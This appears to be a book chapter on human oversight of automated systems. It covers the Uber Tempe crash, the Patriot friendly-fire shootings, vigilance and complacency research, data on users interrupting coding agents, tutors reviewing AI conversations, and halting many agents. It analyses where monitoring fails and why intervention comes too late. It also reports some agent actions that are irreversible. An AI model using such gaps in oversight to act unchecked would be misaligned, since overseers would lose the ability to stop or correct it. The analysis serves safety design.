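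Suppose Gia monitors software that sends a batch of payment instructions to a bank every ten minutes. Just after one batch goes out, a fault makes the software set hundreds of people's benefits to zero, so she has ten minutes to stop it before the next batch. She checks her screen every five minutes. After seeing the zeros, she needs three minutes to rule out a genuine change in the rules, one minute to decide and half a minute to press the stop button, and the software takes another minute to stop. These delays add up to 5.5 minutes, so she has to notice the fault within 4.5. If the fault is equally likely to appear at any point between two checks, she will be in time nine times out of ten.

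Now suppose she also needs her manager's agreement, which takes three minutes to get. That leaves her a minute and a half to notice the fault, which she will do only three times in ten. She has lost most of her power to prevent the harm, even though her button works as well as before.

Baum and Laux distinguish real-time monitoring from periodic review, in which a person looks at what the system has done and can change only what it does next. They call monitoring real-time if she can act before an output takes effect, however much time passes. An office that holds each day's decisions until someone has checked them therefore still has real-time oversight, despite the delay. But when a car brakes by itself in an emergency, the braking is over before the driver could correct it. She can influence it only by adjusting the settings beforehand, much as the research leader set norms for her agent.

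### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and the car's driving, and to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's records:

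| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did | Where Vasquez was looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving | Down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | Down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Not moving, or travelling along the next lane | Down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving, then travelling along the next lane | Down |
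| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it | Down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held off braking for one second | Down |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually | At the road |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the object's past positions, so it could not determine that Herzberg was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing there. The one-second delay was also deliberate, because Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. Uber relied on the driver to deal with real emergencies, but the car did not warn her until the delay was over.

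Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the speed at impact to less than 10 mph in the other three.

Vasquez still had time to stop the car. It came out of a bend 243 feet from the point of impact, 3.9 seconds before the collision, and from then on an attentive driver would normally have had Herzberg in view. The NTSB calculates that the car would have stopped short of her if the driver had braked fully within 1.9 seconds. This estimate is conservative, because a car that brakes to a stop covers only about half the distance it would have covered in the same time at its original speed. The car needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph, which left the driver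 about 2.7 seconds to start braking. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to notice Herzberg, understand that she was crossing and hit the brake would have stopped with more than 70 feet to spare.

Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. The phone's records show that it was streaming a television programme throughout the journey. She looked at that spot for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked up about one second before the impact, too late to avoid it.

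Uber banned its drivers from using phones at the wheel and pointed a camera at each of them, but its managers rarely watched the recordings. When they did watch, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone ever checked Vasquez's recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had also removed the second employee from each car, who took notes on the car's behaviour and could have noticed either the pedestrian or the phone.

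The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the car and the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and Newsday (2023) reports that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

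Vasquez had the power to intervene, since the brake and the steering wheel worked and nobody would have overruled her. Unlike the man on the beach, who could not have saved the child because of the sharks, she would have saved Herzberg if she had tried in time. She failed because nothing that happened on the road during the five seconds that mattered could have changed what she did.

### Two Patriot shootings

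Patriot is an American air-defence system with two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two aircraft from their own side.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the crew. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both men in the aircraft died.

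Vasquez had much less than a minute, and although the Patriot crew were paying attention, they had little chance of understanding what they saw. The Tornado's device for identifying itself as friendly had probably lost power without warning the aircrew. The Patriot unit had not received the codes for a second way of identifying friendly aircraft, and much of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider airspace. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The computer's criteria for identifying missiles were also too broad, covering missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was likely to have.

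If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But they could not have known this, and if the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed them. More time would have helped only if it had brought them better information.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied both incidents for the army, describes the second shooting. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference made a false ballistic missile appear on the screens. The tactical director, the officer in charge, ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. The interceptor flew towards the false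 missile, searched for a target and hit an American F-18. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) identifies the airman killed as Lt. Nathan White.

Under the standby arrangement, a person had to act before anything could fire, rather than step in to stop it. The arrangement failed because the tactical director either did not know or did not remember what his order would do. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, he had causal power but lacked epistemic access. An operator could still have aborted the interceptor in flight, but only after realising that the target was false.

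### Why reliable systems are hard to watch

A year after the shootings, the general responsible for training Patriot crews asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep them vigilant. He described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines towards the end of a watch. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps for two hours and report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the *vigilance decrement*. It affects people who are trying to pay attention, so telling them to try harder does not remove it.

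Unlike a vigilance decrement, complacency comes from a system's good record, which also leads reviewers to skip checks, and a complacent monitor watches less from the start. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. Vasquez's inattention looks more like complacency than a vigilance decrement, since the programme was already streaming when she drove onto the public road. By then she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The NTSB calls her distraction a typical effect of complacency, though most people would also say that she chose to watch television at the wheel.

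In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can leave operators poorly prepared when they are most needed. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest to operators, including failures nobody foresaw. To handle those failures, operators need more skill than someone who does the whole job by hand, but they get less practice. They also have to work out what has been happening before they can act, whereas someone who had been in control all along would already know.

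Suppose a monitor works 2,000 hours a year. If her system fails once every 100 hours, she deals with 20 failures a year and will probably become good at handling them. If engineers improve the system until it fails once every 10,000 hours, she will see one failure every five years on average. She will then probably take longer to notice a failure because she expects none, longer to understand it because she has never seen one like it, and longer to act because she is out of practice.

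The improvement may still be worth having. If she stops 90 per cent of failures in the first case, two a year get past her. If she stops only 30 per cent in the second, one gets past her about every seven years. Bainbridge's argument is a reason not to rely on the monitor to stop the remaining failures, especially if each could be a disaster, but it doesn't show that people would be safer with a less reliable machine.

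An organisation can compensate for some of the loss by rehearsing failures in a simulator, keeping shifts short and checking whether the people monitoring the system are paying attention. After the crash, Uber limited drivers to four hours at the wheel per shift, put a second employee back in each car and installed a camera that alerted the second employee if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. The US Army began training Patriot crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thought the training was still too short, and that it is often unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

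Slowing the system down gives the monitor more time to intervene. Uber restarted its tests at a maximum of 25 mph. At that speed, a driver who first saw a pedestrian 243 feet ahead would have about six seconds to start braking, more than twice as long as at 44 mph.

### The moral crumple zone

M. C. Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person absorbs the blame, which protects the machine and its makers' reputation. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, where early accounts blamed the operators even though their instruments had misled them about a valve that was stuck open.

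Blaming someone for failing to stop a machine is unfair if she could not have stopped it in time with the information and equipment she had. It is also unfair if her only lapse was one that almost anybody in that job would eventually make, at least if she did not choose the conditions that made it likely.

The crew that shot down the Tornado have a strong defence on the first ground. They followed the rules of engagement, and other people had left them without the codes and radio links they needed.

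The tactical director's case is harder to judge. An army board recommended a formal reprimand because he had not aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this unwarranted and obvious hindsight bias, since the board knew by then that the missile on the screen was not real. The board might have had better grounds for faulting the order itself, because we can expect an officer to know which mode his launchers are in. But the army had relied on automatic mode while reducing its crews' training and experience, so it shares responsibility for his mistake.

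Vasquez could have stopped the car in time, so she can't use the first defence. The second would suit a different driver, one who watches the road conscientiously for forty minutes and then lets her mind wander for three seconds just as the car leaves the bend. She would miss her chance to stop, but nobody can watch a road for hours without such lapses, and it would be harsh to convict her of a crime. The second defence doesn't suit Vasquez because she was watching television, which is much easier to avoid than a brief lapse of attention.

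Her lawyers disputed this account, claiming that she was looking at a messaging app for Uber's employees while the programme played (Fox News, 2023). If so, it would matter a great deal whether Uber expected its drivers to read messages while the car was moving. No jury ruled on the dispute, because she pleaded guilty. The plea agreement provided for the charge to become a misdemeanour, according to Scripps News.

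Even if Vasquez deserved blame, she could still have served as a crumple zone for Uber. The company knew from its own recordings that drivers used their phones, removed the colleague who might have stopped them, and still made the driver its main protection against a fatal crash. Her guilt doesn't reduce Uber's, just as an assassin isn't excused because a second one also fired. The law divided the consequences unfairly by giving one employee a criminal record and sparing the people who designed the arrangement.

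### Interrupting AI agents

Programmers who use coding agents can approve each command, or let the agent run and interrupt it if something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users of its own agent, Claude Code, divide their effort between the two. It measures the agent's work in *turns*. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

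| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without asking for any approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. Anthropic concludes that they have moved from approving actions to actively monitoring the agent, and argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action.

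The figures also fit other explanations. Someone who approves each command can stop the agent by refusing one, so she has less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and harder tasks need more correction. An interruption rate, like an override rate, doesn't show how many errors the user missed. Most interruptions were not attempts to prevent harm. In about a third, the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

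Fewer interventions can be a good sign. Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, and over the same period the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The time available to intervene varies widely. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so the user will soon see the result. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Few people will watch a screen closely for 45 minutes, and those who try will face the decline in vigilance that Mackworth found.

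This is less alarming when an agent can stop and ask, because the user then doesn't have to notice the problem herself. On complex tasks, Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. But asking protects the user only when the agent detects its own uncertainty. The software in Uber's car repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg, and if Uber had treated such changes as a reason to slow down or sound an alarm, Vasquez might have had several more seconds to react.

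The user may also be able to undo what the agent has done, so she can step in at any time before the damage becomes permanent. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions, including some like sending an email to a customer.

### Reviewing what a system has already done

When nobody can watch every conversation or action, organisations often have people read a selection of the records later. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who did this for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with statistics exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behaviour. If every student had one conversation a week, that minimum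 would cover about a quarter of the conversations.

The tutors found the work repetitive, and most of them could not tell whether their comments made any difference. For the first two months the comments had no effect, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them affect students. In the ninth week, the researchers used the comments to revise the assistant's instructions so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer. They also gave the tutors new tools, such as a filter for choosing which conversations to read and a way to message students directly.

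The filter made the work more interesting and a page for sharing conversations gave the tutors a sense of community, but they remained unsure whether their comments mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot make up for the problem when overseers' comments do not affect what the system does. A tutor who doubts that anyone will act on her comments has less reason to read carefully, so a lack of power can also weaken responsiveness. The study did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught.

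Periodic review also comes too late for the first person affected. If the assistant teaches a student a wrong formula on Monday and a tutor reads the conversation on Friday, the tutor can protect next week's students, but she can help this one only by contacting him before he uses the formula in an exam.

### Halting many agents at once

An AI company may need to stop many agents at once. Suppose it has a central system that stops the output of every agent on a job within 35 seconds of a halt order.

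The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order to halt, so they cover only the last part of the time budget. An agent that acts every two seconds could take another 17 actions before it stopped, and a thousand such agents could take about 17,000. If people needed ten minutes to notice the problem, understand it and decide to halt the job, the agents would already have taken 300,000 actions. Cutting the halt time from 35 seconds to five would shorten the whole delay by less than 5 per cent, while noticing the problem five minutes sooner would nearly halve it.

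A halt would also not undo what the agents had done in the meantime. It prevents further output, but someone would still have to recall the messages the agents had sent, restore the files they had deleted and shut down any programs they had left running.
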